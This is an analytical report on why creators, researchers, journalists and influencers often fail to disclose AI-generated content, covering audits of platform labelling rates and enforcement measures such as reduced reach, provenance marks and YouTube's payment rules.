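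Economists call this unravelling, and it could in principle apply to AI. Suppose a feed contains equal numbers of four kinds of video, and viewers would value them as follows if they knew how people had made them:

- filmed without AI, 10
- filmed, with AI used to tidy the picture, 8
- written by a person but with AI pictures, 5
- wholly generated, 2.

If no makers disclose how they made their videos, viewers value every video at the average, 6.25. Makers of the first two kinds gain by disclosing. Once they do, the average value of the undisclosed videos drops to 3.5, so the people who wrote their own scripts disclose as well. Only the wholly generated videos remain undisclosed, and viewers can identify them without a label. If this happened in practice, a labelling law would be unnecessary. Economists have used the same reasoning to argue against compulsory disclosure in other markets.

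*Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice*, a survey of this research, lists eight conditions that the argument needs, and notes that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. Restaurants, for example, usually did not display their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Slop meets one of the conditions, because producers know whether they used AI, but it does not meet some of the others.

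Grossman assumes that sellers can't lie and that buyers can check their claims for free. A buyer can open a box and count the apples, but a viewer can't check that a person carved the wooden statue in a photograph. The caption on crab Jesus made that kind of claim. If slop producers can make the same claim as real woodcarvers, it is worthless as evidence, and the carvers have no easy way to set themselves apart.

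Viewers must also notice that something is missing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. In equilibrium the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything. Milgrom notes that this depends on whether the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. A box without a number on it looks incomplete, but a post without an AI label looks like nearly every other post, because people who film their own dogs rarely say they didn't use AI.

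Even people who know that information is missing often aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could show or hide information and another had to guess it. Players showed favourable information and hid unfavourable information. Many guessers were too trusting when the other player hid something, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Someone scrolling through a feed gets almost no such feedback, since nobody tells them later which pictures were real.

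Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as better, but some people seek out AI cat dramas while others despise them. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that keeping quiet can be the safest course for someone who doesn't know the audience's preferences. That applies most to careful creators who don't know whether their followers mind AI. These creators also face a problem that the survey illustrates with cigarettes. Manufacturers have all been reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even those whose brands are less harmful, because the subject puts people off smoking altogether. Similarly, a creator who writes "made with AI, but I checked every fact" may lose more viewers by mentioning AI than they win back by mentioning the fact-checking.

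If viewers did start to suspect unlabelled content of being AI-generated, disclosing would add less stigma. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) models this for economists who use AI in their papers. For an author working alone, the extra stigma of disclosing is *s(1 − r)*, where *s* is the full stigma of known AI use and *r* is the probability that readers already assign to AI use in a paper that doesn't mention it. Disclosing adds 90 percent of the full stigma if *r* is 0.1, but only 10 percent if *r* is 0.9, because readers already think AI use is likely. In the paper's sample, 1,167 of 16,300 working papers from after 2022, about 7 percent, contain a disclosure. The study warns that the lack of a disclosure in the rest doesn't show that their authors avoided AI.

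If people distrusted images in general, slop producers would therefore have much less reason to hide their use of AI. But people would also distrust honest photographs, and honest photographers would have no easy way to regain that trust.

### Why disapproval doesn't reach the producer

People often follow rules that cost them money because others would think badly of them if they didn't. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe those others think everyone should. Someone who loses either expectation may stop, even if they still approve of the norm.

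The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how fishers, farmers and others manage shared resources without a government forcing them to. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), she assumes that groups contain "rational egoists", who consider only their own gain, "conditional cooperators", who do their share if others do, and "willing punishers", who will go to some trouble to penalise cheats. Cooperation is more likely to begin when people know how the others have behaved. Shared resources tend to last when the group has clear boundaries, members keep watch on one another, members who benefit more contribute more under the rules, and punishments start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence.

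Each unlabelled fake slightly reduces a feed's supply of trustworthy pictures, much as each catch reduces the stock of a fishery. But hardly any of the conditions that lead people to conserve a shared resource hold for a producer who runs several anonymous accounts aimed at another country.

A slop producer has little reason to expect others to disclose. Producers copy videos that went viral, often without a label, and the people who make tutorials or post in producers' Facebook groups judge a method by what it earns. Fazal Rahman, the Pakistani creator who spoke to the BBC, said that he made no Holocaust images, which suggests that some producers avoid certain subjects. But there is no sign of a similar norm about labels.

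Most of the people who think slop producers should disclose are strangers to them. Li and Banks analysed 516 posts and comments about AI slop from six Reddit communities and found much moral condemnation, for example of videos showing cruelty to animals. A producer in Lahore or Hanoi need not read any of it. Followers of the Quran accounts run by the man behind Britain Today need never learn about his Islamophobic videos. He could remain anonymous to the people he offended and still be respectable among the people he knew.

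A viewer who scolds a producer in the comments may even bring the video more views, because recommendation systems treat engagement as interest. Viewers can tap "Not interested" instead, but the producer never sees this, and according to research that Li and Banks cite, it often seems ineffective.

Unlabelled AI content is hard to police because viewers often can't recognise it. Even when they can, the producer's record doesn't last. Many of the Facebook Pages in the Stanford study had changed their names, and a new account has no history. This also defeats penalties that increase with each offence, since the platform has to know that the same person committed them all. The producer also bears the whole burden of labelling, while the benefit goes to viewers the producer will never meet.

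More of the conditions hold on Steam, where a games studio sells under its own name and depends on its reviews, often for years. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* describes players who compare a studio's AI disclosure with what they see in the game and even look up archived material. These players both monitor studios and punish them, since a bad review reduces the studio's sales. Steam's own rule would probably achieve less without them.

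The same reasoning suggests that some makers of slop could respond to a norm of labelling. Someone who posts AI cartoons under a single name, talks with fans and hopes for sponsors has a reputation to protect, and may well be a conditional cooperator who would label if other cartoonists did. Producers who only want quick money are more likely to be egoists, partly because the business attracts people who don't mind breaking the norm and lets them profit from it.

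### Ignorance, misunderstanding and evasion

We can't tell from a missing label why the producer left it off. Published interviews with slop producers deal mostly with money and methods, and reveal little about whether the producers had read any labelling rule. Wu and colleagues' model fits only one of three possible explanations.

Some producers probably don't know the labelling rules, which differ between platforms. A person may post to several platforms in languages they barely read. The man behind Britain Today claimed he doesn't check what his own videos say, and someone like that is unlikely to have studied Meta's labelling policy. Even a large penalty can't influence a producer who has never heard of it.

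Others know the rule but think it doesn't cover them, and they are often right. Posting AI pictures of kitchens on Facebook or AI cartoons on YouTube breaks neither platform's labelling rules. But some producers could easily be mistaken. Someone who mutes a real video and adds AI narration may think of the result as real footage, even if the platform requires a label for the AI voice.

The best evidence of this confusion comes from researchers, who have more practice than most people at following disclosure rules. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports that participants were unsure which uses of AI they had to declare, and several asked for guidance, including one who wanted "a clear threshold". They often saw disclosure as an honour system because nobody could verify it. One would mention AI only if its use "was substantial", and several preferred to describe it vaguely because they worried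 about what readers would think.

A person who expects to lose readers by disclosing has a reason to decide that their own AI use wasn't substantial, and may sincerely believe it, so a misunderstanding can also be partly an evasion. Rules also change. Steam narrowed its disclosure requirement to AI content that ships with the game, leaving out AI tools used in development, so a studio that disclosed nothing might have broken the old rule but complied with the new one.

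The remaining producers know that the rule covers them and ignore it. Some show this by cropping out a watermark, stripping a file's metadata, or labelling their harmless cartoons but not their fake news. The model describes these producers, who will disclose only if the expected loss from concealing is larger than the gain.

A mild first penalty, such as a warning that includes the rule, would suit all three cases. It would inform producers who didn't know the rule, correct those who had misread the definition, and warn evaders that the next penalty would be larger. But a producer who opens a new account after each warning will always look like a beginner who hasn't read the rules.

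## How often is AI content labelled when a rule asks for it?

Penalties deter people only if someone notices the missing labels, and outside researchers have done much of that checking. Some collect posts from ordinary users, identify the AI-made ones and count how many are labelled, which measures labelling by creators and platforms together. Others upload their own AI content without declaring it and see whether the platform adds a label, which measures only the platform's labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues did both in August and September 2026.

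### Four platforms in August 2026

At the end of August the team searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from fresh accounts, using 20 keywords. Fifteen were on subjects where a fake could harm public life, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and the other five were about AI, such as "madewithai". This gave them 10,722 posts, all short videos on Instagram and YouTube.

To find out which of these posts AI had made, three researchers checked a random sample of 500 by hand, 125 from each platform. They looked for clear visual signs that a post was synthetic, then applied the European Commission's definition of a deepfake from the point of view of someone with little digital experience who watches a post once at normal speed. At least two people judged every post, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

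They classed 177 of the 500 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those as deepfakes. The other 102 included infographics, illustrations and scenes that could never happen. So more than half of the synthetic posts, and probably much of the slop, were not the kind of content that needs a visible label under EU law.

The sensitive keywords produced 400 of the 500 posts and 43 of the deepfakes. Of those 43, 14 (33 percent) had an AI label. The study's abstract describes the labels as applied by the platforms, but the count also includes labels that creators added with the platforms' own tools. Including captions that mentioned AI would hardly change the result, since only one of the 43 had one. Where the team could see view counts, the deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The average was 8 million because a few had far more views than the rest.

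The sample had only 43 posts, so even if they had been drawn at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20 and 47 percent. Each platform supplied about 11 posts on average, so one more label would raise a platform's rate by about nine points, and the figures can't show which platform does best. The sample also depended on the team's keywords and on what each platform recommended to a new account. The coders counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had judged genuine or unclear turned out to have AI labels.

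The 33 percent is not quite a compliance rate either, because X doesn't require creators to label anything and the AI Act exempts hobbyists and older videos. The rules of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are a fairer standard because they cover realistic video no matter who posts it. On each of those platforms, at least half of the AI content found with the sensitive keywords had no label.

Labels were more common in the hand-checked sample as a whole. Of the 141 posts that the team thought AI or 3D software had made, 58 percent had a label or a visible notice in the picture. In 14 posts, the only mark in the picture was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which would be easy to miss. The AI keywords raise the average, because someone who writes "madewithai" in a caption has already decided to be open about it.

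The first two columns of figures below give the share of posts in the full dataset that had a label, whether or not AI made them. The last column gives the results of the test uploads.

| Platform | Posts with a label, AI keywords | Posts with a label, sensitive keywords | Test uploads that the platform labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74% | 19% | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% | 10 of 17 |
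| X | 18% | 1% | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% | 5 of 8 |

On Instagram, 40 percent of the labels appeared only in the post's description, out of plain view, as did 18 percent on YouTube.

An audit like this also misses posts that platforms have already removed. Instagram reports its moderation decisions to an EU database, and almost all the decisions it has reported about synthetic media since January 2025 were to remove a post or reduce its reach. A platform with a low labelling rate could still be doing something useful by removing its worst fakes.

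### What the platforms notice by themselves

On 21 September the team used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from an empty account without declaring that AI had made them. YouTube received only the eight videos. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent.

Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable mark that free tools could find, so the platforms missed many that they could have caught. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube missed a video made with OpenAI's model, even though it carried Content Credentials. X labelled files from only four of the ten tools, including its own Grok. YouTube labelled a video from Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark, which suggests that its newer detection system looks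 at more than metadata.

The test also gives limited evidence of how Chinese rules work abroad. Kling, an AI tool from the Chinese company Kuaishou, put both a hidden mark and a visible watermark on its files, much as China's labelling Measures require. But of the seven Kling uploads to foreign platforms, only one, a video on TikTok, got a label.

China's rule would be the best test of a labelling law, because it covers all AI content and applies to AI services, users and platforms. None of the audits described here covered a platform inside mainland China, so they can't show whether users there declare more of their AI content than users elsewhere, or whether platforms there catch more undeclared content.

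Before deleting the test posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded those they could and checked the files again. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the file. A video can therefore lose its mark when it moves between platforms, even if nobody meant to hide that it was AI-generated.

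The test used one new account, one day of uploads and at most two files per tool, so it is better at finding failures than at measuring how common they are.

### Earlier audits

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, one of two audits the non-profit AI Forensics carried out in 2025, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland that June. On TikTok, 42 percent of the AI content in the first collection had a label or a disclosure in the caption. In a second collection later that month, the figure was 59 percent, which shows how much such samples can vary. On Instagram, three of 13 AI posts had labels. On TikTok, 53 percent of videos made entirely with AI had a label, compared with 17 percent of videos that mixed AI with ordinary footage.

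The second audit is closer to the subject of slop. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI content, and collected 43,798 of their posts between 13 August and 13 September. They published a breakdown for 25,150 posts:

| Disclosure | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| Creator used TikTok's label | 30.3% |
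| Creator mentioned AI only in the caption or hashtags | 11.7% |
| TikTok added its own label | 1.4% |
| TikTok's system seems to have recorded the post as not AI | 1.2% |

TikTok's rule covers realistic scenes and people, and some of the accounts posted cartoons, so not all of the unlabelled posts broke it. The accounts may also not be typical of AI slop, because the researchers found them by training a TikTok feed to show AI content, and the feed came to favour sexualised images of women.

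Of the 379 accounts the researchers checked, 38 always labelled their posts, 112 never did, and 229 labelled only some. The inconsistent accounts evidently knew how to disclose. Most accounts that mentioned AI in a caption did so near the start, where viewers could see it, so they don't seem to have been hiding it. A few accounts removed the AI hashtag from a video for a day and then put it back, so at least some producers were apparently thinking about how the label affected their views.

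In October 2025 Indicator reported that five platforms had labelled only 169 of the 516 AI posts it had uploaded as a test, about a third. TikTok had labelled only videos from its own AI tool. In a second test, published in March 2026, Indicator uploaded more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The result depended partly on the device used for the upload. According to the press standards body IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so a platform could do well with one company's files and badly with another's.

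Six months later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found higher rates on all three platforms that both tests covered. Instagram's rose from 14 to 82 percent. The tests used different tools and may have differed in how they treated labels that appear only in a post's description, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. A likely cause of YouTube's increase is that the company began labelling AI videos whether or not their creators disclose them, as The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) reports. In the September audit, YouTube videos uploaded since July were much more likely to have a label than earlier ones.

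Platforms also now add many of the labels themselves. Creators added about 96 percent of the official labels in the 2025 sample of TikTok accounts, but only 37 percent of those on TikTok and 42 percent of those on Instagram in the 2026 dataset. The 2025 sample consisted of dedicated AI accounts and the 2026 dataset of search results, but the change is too large to come from that difference alone.

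So a rising labelling rate doesn't mean that creators have become more honest. If the 14 labels on deepfakes divided in roughly the same way, creators would have labelled only about six of the 43, or 14 percent. That is a rough estimate from very few posts, and some creators may not tick the box because they expect the platform to label the video.

### Researchers and journals

If slop producers leave labels off mainly because they are anonymous, people who publish under their own names should label AI content much more often. Researchers are a good test of this, because their careers depend on what they publish and many journals now require them to disclose AI use.

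He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them, about 70 percent, required authors to declare AI help with writing. The researchers then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found such a declaration in 76 of them, about 0.1 percent.

The 0.1 percent is a share of all papers, including those written without AI. He and Bu estimated how common AI text was by comparing the adjectives in abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing. This works for large groups of papers but can't identify which ones AI helped to write. In the first three months of 2025, 0.43 percent of papers included a declaration of AI use, and about 40 times as many had statistical signs of it. So perhaps 2.5 percent of authors who used AI disclosed it.

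Some of the gap has innocent explanations. The method can't distinguish papers written by AI from papers whose grammar AI corrected, and authors may not think a grammar check needs declaring. A few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or an online form, which readers never see. Some of the policies were also new, and a paper can take many months to appear.

Still, there is little sign that the policies changed what authors did. AI text spread just as quickly in journals with a policy as in journals without one. About 70 percent of journals had a policy, and these journals published two thirds of the papers with a declaration, roughly the share expected if the policies had no effect.

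Authors seem to disclose AI use more often when a journal asks them at submission. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector of AI-generated text over manuscripts sent to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 23 percent of abstracts from 2024. False alarms can explain very little of this, because it flagged only 0.22 percent of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed. The association requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit, but fewer than 25 percent disclosed theirs, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

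Two large groups of medical journals, JAMA Network and BMJ, have published figures on manuscripts submitted after they began requiring authors to disclose AI use. According to a MedPage Today article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the studies covered more than 105,000 manuscripts sent to JAMA Network journals and more than 25,000 sent to BMJ journals. The share of manuscripts whose authors disclosed AI use more than doubled at JAMA, to about 6 percent, and was 5.7 percent at the BMJ journals in 2024. If AI use there was as common as at the cancer journals, about a quarter of the authors who used it disclosed it. That matches the rate at the cancer journals, although the fields may differ.

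Readers see fewer disclosures than editors do. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports AI-use disclosures in 51 of 2,046 published papers, or 2.5 percent. That total includes any papers written without AI.

One plausible reason for the difference is that authors who must answer a direct question on a form have to lie to conceal AI use, while those who must remember a line in the journal's instructions can just leave it unmentioned. But the comparison is between submitted manuscripts and published papers, and editors may have rejected some manuscripts whose authors disclosed AI use.

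Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA study, thinks authors underreport AI use even when asked. "We simply have to trust authors to be honest," he told MedPage Today. Authors may be right to worry about how editors will react. At the cancer journals, manuscripts with AI text were substantially more likely to be rejected before peer review, though editors may have rejected them for other reasons, since weaker papers may also contain more AI text.

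The cancer journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, but the ban seems to have worked only briefly. The number of reviews that the detector flagged fell, then began to rise again. The editors who choose reviewers know who they are, though authors usually don't.

### Newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) studied 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. A detector from Pangram Labs, some of whose staff worked on the study, classed 9.1 percent of the articles as wholly or partly AI-generated.

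The team checked 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI. Seven of them (3.5 percent) had one. Of the 200 papers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, so most of the writers broke at most a disclosure norm, not a published rule.

Some AI use may go undisclosed because people didn't know about it. The detector classed one article as human-written but flagged a quotation in it as AI text, which the interviewee had probably supplied. About 43 percent of the flagged articles in the full dataset mixed human and AI writing, and some of those journalists may have used AI only to edit. The researchers could not tell how much AI had contributed to any of these articles.

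The flagged articles still seem to have been written less carefully than the rest. The team found at least one invented or wrong claim, such as a made-up quotation, in 41 of 100 articles that the detector had classed as AI-generated, compared with five of 100 classed as human-written. Readers therefore had good reason to want to know which articles were AI-generated.

Opinion pages are a harder test of the argument about reputation, because their guest writers are often famous. Russell and colleagues examined 44,803 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. In the summer of 2025, an AI detector flagged 4.6 percent of the papers' opinion pieces, against 0.7 percent of their other articles. Almost none of the flagged pieces disclosed any AI use, and their writers included senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. The detector hardly ever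 flagged pieces by regular columnists. It flagged only five of more than 5,000 opinion pieces published before December 2022, so false alarms could explain some individual cases but not the rise since then.

A byline doesn't guarantee a real author, either. The team found an outlet called the Argonaut whose articles were all classed as AI-generated and published under the names of reporters who seem not to exist.

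### Influencers and advertising

Influencer advertising suggests that time alone may not raise the low rates, though AI disclosure rules are new and people could still be learning them. EU consumer law has required people who are paid to promote something to say so for more than 15 years, and national authorities can fine those who don't.

In 2024 the European Commission and national consumer authorities published a check of 576 influencers. Of these, 97 percent posted commercial content, but only 20 percent consistently disclosed it as advertising. Influencers aren't anonymous, since their income depends on being recognised, and few could claim not to know that a company was paying them. The AI-only accounts on TikTok did only a little worse by a similar standard, with 10 percent labelling everything they posted.

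An influencer who declares nine advertisements out of ten does not count as disclosing consistently, so the true share of advertisements that carry a notice must be higher than 20 percent. Similarly, the share of AI posts labelled on TikTok was well above 10 percent.

Private enforcement looks just as patchy. Indicator investigated marketers who pay creators to make promotional videos that look spontaneous. TikTok told the publication that it may keep undisclosed advertisements out of its main feed, ban accounts or add a "Paid promotion" label itself. Most or all of the videos on several accounts disappeared only after the reporters contacted TikTok and the companies behind the campaigns. It is unclear who took them down.

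### Does anonymity explain the missing labels?

The table compares the main cases. The percentages don't all measure the same thing, so they are a rough guide at best.

| Case | Rule | Who is bound | Sanction | Share disclosed | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes on four platforms, 2026 | Platform rules, though X only invites creators to label | Account holders, often anonymous | Removal, less reach or a ban | 33%, including labels from the platform | Coders identified deepfakes by eye |
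| AI-only TikTok accounts, 2025 | TikTok's rule on realistic AI content | Account holders, often anonymous | Removal, less reach or a ban | 43%, including captions | Researchers followed accounts that post almost only AI content |
| Published research papers, early 2025 | About 70% of the journals required a statement | Named authors | Up to the journal | About 2.5% of papers with signs of AI | Word statistics, plus a search for statements |
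| Manuscripts sent to cancer journals, 2024 | Publisher required disclosure at submission | Named authors | Up to the publisher | Under 25% of authors | The publisher's own analysis |
| American newspapers, 2025 | Usually no public rule | Named journalists and guest writers | Usually none published | 3.5% of flagged articles | A detector, then reading by hand |
| Influencers' advertising in Europe, 2024 | Consumer law | Influencers, usually well known to followers | Fines | 20% of influencers, consistently | Authorities checked their posts |

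Named authors have some of the lowest labelling rates, so anonymity does not seem to be the main reason for missing labels. People with a reputation and a career to protect evidently conceal AI use too. Even without the labels that TikTok added, the AI-only accounts disclosed AI use in 42 percent of their posts, far more often than scholars or newspapers did.

The comparison doesn't prove that anonymity makes no difference, because the groups differ in other ways. A video made entirely with AI often looks AI-generated, so its creator gains less by not disclosing it than a scholar whose AI-assisted prose passes for their own. TikTok also gives creators a disclosure box to tick when they post. And a scholar who had AI improve a few sentences has a better excuse for not mentioning it than someone who generated a whole video. A better test would compare named and anonymous creators who post the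 same kind of AI video on the same platform, which none of these studies did.

The case for reputation as a safeguard also assumes that somebody will discover the undisclosed AI use. In Wu and colleagues' model, if the platform doesn't punish nondisclosure, a known creator who faces the average label penalty on TikTok does better by disclosing only when the chance of exposure is above about 27 percent. Editors and readers rarely check individual papers or articles for AI use. Detectors flagged thousands of them in these studies, but the researchers used the results to estimate totals, not to accuse anyone.

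A reputation can also be a reason not to disclose AI use. An anonymous account that labels a cat video may lose some views, but a professor who admits that AI wrote part of a paper may lose the respect of colleagues, and a senator who discloses AI use may look as if someone else does the thinking. For these people, the label penalty falls on everything they have done, not just one post, so they have more to lose from disclosing as well as from getting caught.

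Punishment hurts more when people publish under their own names. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that arXiv, the largest archive of papers not yet peer reviewed, will ban scientists for a year if their work contains invented references or other obvious signs of unchecked AI text. A banned scientist can't easily come back under a new name, whereas the owner of a banned Facebook page can. But arXiv is punishing carelessness, not a missing disclosure, so an author who uses AI without saying so and checks the result doesn't risk a ban.

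## What could work if producers will not disclose?

Professors, opinion writers and anonymous Page owners conceal their AI use, so a rule that relies on self-disclosure will miss a lot of it. Platforms and publishers have begun to try measures that depend less on the producer's word. Most of these measures are less than 18 months old, and few have been independently tested.

### Less reach for unlabelled posts

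On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would stop recommending realistic AI content that lacks a label ("Evolving our approach to labeling AI-generated content", quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). When Meta detects such a post, it tells the creator that it has limited the post's reach. The post becomes eligible for recommendation again if the creator adds a label or requests a review that succeeds. If an account keeps posting unlabelled AI content, Meta stops recommending the whole account to new people.

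The rule covers still pictures, which Meta had previously left out. An older Meta help page gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of one that needed no label. The test now is whether someone "could reasonably mistake" the picture for a real photo, according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. The AI kitchen with 40 million views would need a label today, but Shrimp Jesus almost certainly wouldn't. Cartoons and small edits, such as beauty filters and colour correction, are exempt. Harrison Dupré points out that Instagram will not crack down on the AI dramas about cruel fruits either.

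Losing recommendations hurts slop producers more than most people who post, because they depend on viewers who don't follow them. When FutureRiderUS's videos went from thousands of views to millions, nearly all the extra viewers must have been people who had never heard of the account. But KBY Technologies notes that followers still see an unlabelled post even when it isn't recommended, so a producer who has bought a page with 300,000 followers keeps that audience.

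The rule is lenient on a single post, because a producer can leave the label off and add it only if Meta notices. Until then, the post earns whatever an unlabelled post earns. The penalty for repeat offenders makes this risky. Suppose three detections were enough for the whole account to lose recommendations, and the producer posts seven unlabelled videos a day. If Meta detected 60 percent of them, the account would lose recommendations after about five posts, or less than a day. Even if Meta detected only 10 percent, it would take about 30 posts, or a little over four days.

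That arithmetic is too optimistic because it treats each post's chance of detection as independent. KBY Technologies reports that, by Meta's own account, detection depends on industry metadata standards. A producer whose tool writes no metadata, or who always strips it, could post thousands of videos without being detected. The rule will mostly catch people who don't know about metadata or don't bother to remove it. That may still be a large group, because many producers work from a phone while following a tutorial.

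Instagram and its video editor, Edits, also now warn people before they post if a file shows signs of AI, and can add the label automatically. This should help producers who didn't know the rule or forgot that an editing app had used AI. But it could also help people who are evading the rule, by alerting them to a remaining mark before they post, when they can still remove it.

A labelled post may reach fewer people on Instagram, even without a penalty from Meta, if recommendations there respond to likes and shares. On TikTok, viewers gave posts known to be AI-made about 7 percent less engagement. KBY Technologies therefore seems too quick to conclude, from Meta's statement that a label doesn't reduce a post's visibility, that the main reason to leave it off has gone.

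The rule will also penalise some honest people. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. KBY Technologies cites a report that most reviews should finish within a few days, which is a long time for a news photograph. A photographer who can't wait could resolve the problem faster by putting an AI label on a real picture.

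Instagram had already applied the same penalty to a narrower group. In August 2026 it began limiting recommendations for accounts built around an AI-generated person unless they carry an "AI-generated profile" label. Marketing-Interactive reports that creators who merely use AI tools don't have to label their whole account. Bell (2026) noted in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that the app was not cracking down on other kinds of slop.

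YouTube has used a gentler system since May 2026. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the platform adds a label itself if the creator discloses nothing and its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. The label appears directly below long videos and on top of short ones. Creators who disagree can change the disclosure status in YouTube Studio, the tool for managing their channels. This spares wrongly labelled creators an appeal, but it also lets dishonest ones remove the label. YouTube makes the label permanent only in a few cases, such as videos made with its own AI tools and files whose metadata records that they are fully AI-generated.

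The post describing YouTube's system mentions no penalty for producers who are caught. The system can correct what viewers are told about some videos, but on its own it gives producers no reason to tell the truth next time. Meta's rule gives them a reason if Meta enforces it. Harrison Dupré doubts that it will, because Futurism has repeatedly found realistic AI videos of abuse that Meta failed to remove. But Instagram did label 14 of the 17 undeclared files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September. Nobody has yet measured whether Meta's new penalty changes what producers do.

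### Marks from the AI tool

Meta's detection and YouTube's permanent labels both work best when the AI tool has marked the file. The producer does not have to do anything, but the tool must add the mark, the mark must survive until the file reaches the platform, and the platform must read it and show viewers a label. Even if each step works most of the time, many files could go unlabelled. For example, if nine in ten files start with a mark, seven in ten marks survive, and platforms read and label eight in ten of those, viewers would see a label on only about half of the files.

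Marks can still produce labels in very large numbers. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that in 29 days of October 2024 users saw AI labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. Meta added labels when it found standard marks in an image or when people disclosed their AI use. It didn't count the two kinds of label separately or estimate how much AI content went unlabelled, so the figures can't show how well marks work.

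Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, thinks Meta should use marks much more. Its decision on an AI video from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), calls on Meta to give users details about the origin of media at scale, based on provenance standards. The Board also wants stronger detection tools, because marks alone can't cover everything.

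Automatic marking is hardest to ensure when developers publish the trained model itself. People can then run it on their own computers, and can often delete the step that adds a watermark or metadata. The EU's duty to mark output applies to free and open-source systems too, but authorities can't easily inspect a copy on somebody's laptop.

Some AI videos are made without an image generator. For example, a language model can write a program that draws an animated explainer. Ordinary drawing software then produces the video file, so there is no AI system at the last step to put a mark in it.

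Strict treatment of marked files could also push producers towards unmarked tools. On YouTube, a creator can remove an automatic label from an unmarked video but not from one whose metadata identifies it as AI-generated, so anyone planning to deceive people has a reason to choose a tool that doesn't add that metadata. It's unclear how many would. The teenager who made the French coup video used OpenAI's Sora 2 on his phone and doesn't seem to have tried hard to hide anything. If the file still had its Content Credentials when it reached Facebook, the platform could have labelled it without asking him.

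### Withholding pay

Labels do not take away a producer's income. YouTube has a separate rule about which videos it will pay for, and it applies whether or not the producer discloses AI use. On 15 July 2025 the company renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. It called this a minor update, since such videos had never qualified for payment.

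Under YouTube's payment policy, the average viewer must be able to clearly tell that a channel's videos differ from one another. A channel may use the same introduction every time if the substance varies, but it may not rely on templates, slideshows with hardly any commentary, or readings of text from other websites. For example, YouTube won't pay for AI content made with generic templates and without the creator's "original, authentic insights or perspective". A separate rule excludes videos copied from elsewhere without substantive changes, which might cover a muted Douyin video reposted on YouTube with a translated voice-over.

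Reviewers don't watch every video on a channel, but they may look at its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the ones that account for most of its watch time. If they find a breach, YouTube can stop paying the entire channel, which is a much stronger deterrent than taking one video's income. The penalty model suggests that losing one video's income would often be too little. YouTube can also withhold money it hasn't yet paid out, and the owner isn't allowed to use another channel to get round the decision.

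Payment rules may be harder to escape than labelling rules because a platform has to know whom it is paying. Someone can open a new account under an invented name in minutes, but the money still has to reach a real person or company. Producers can get around this by borrowing a relative's details or buying an account that already qualifies, but the rules still add work and expense to a business that depends on keeping both low.

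There is less evidence on results than the headlines suggest. In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named fighting slop a priority for the year (Bloomberg, *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026*, 2026). Kapwing then checked the 100 most-subscribed slop channels it had identified. According to Net Influencer, 11 were gone and five more had no videos left. Together the 16 had 35 million subscribers, 4.7 billion views and an estimated income of $9.8 million a year. That income is about 8 percent of Kapwing's total for all the slop channels it surveyed, and the estimate rests on the same rough guesses about advertising rates.

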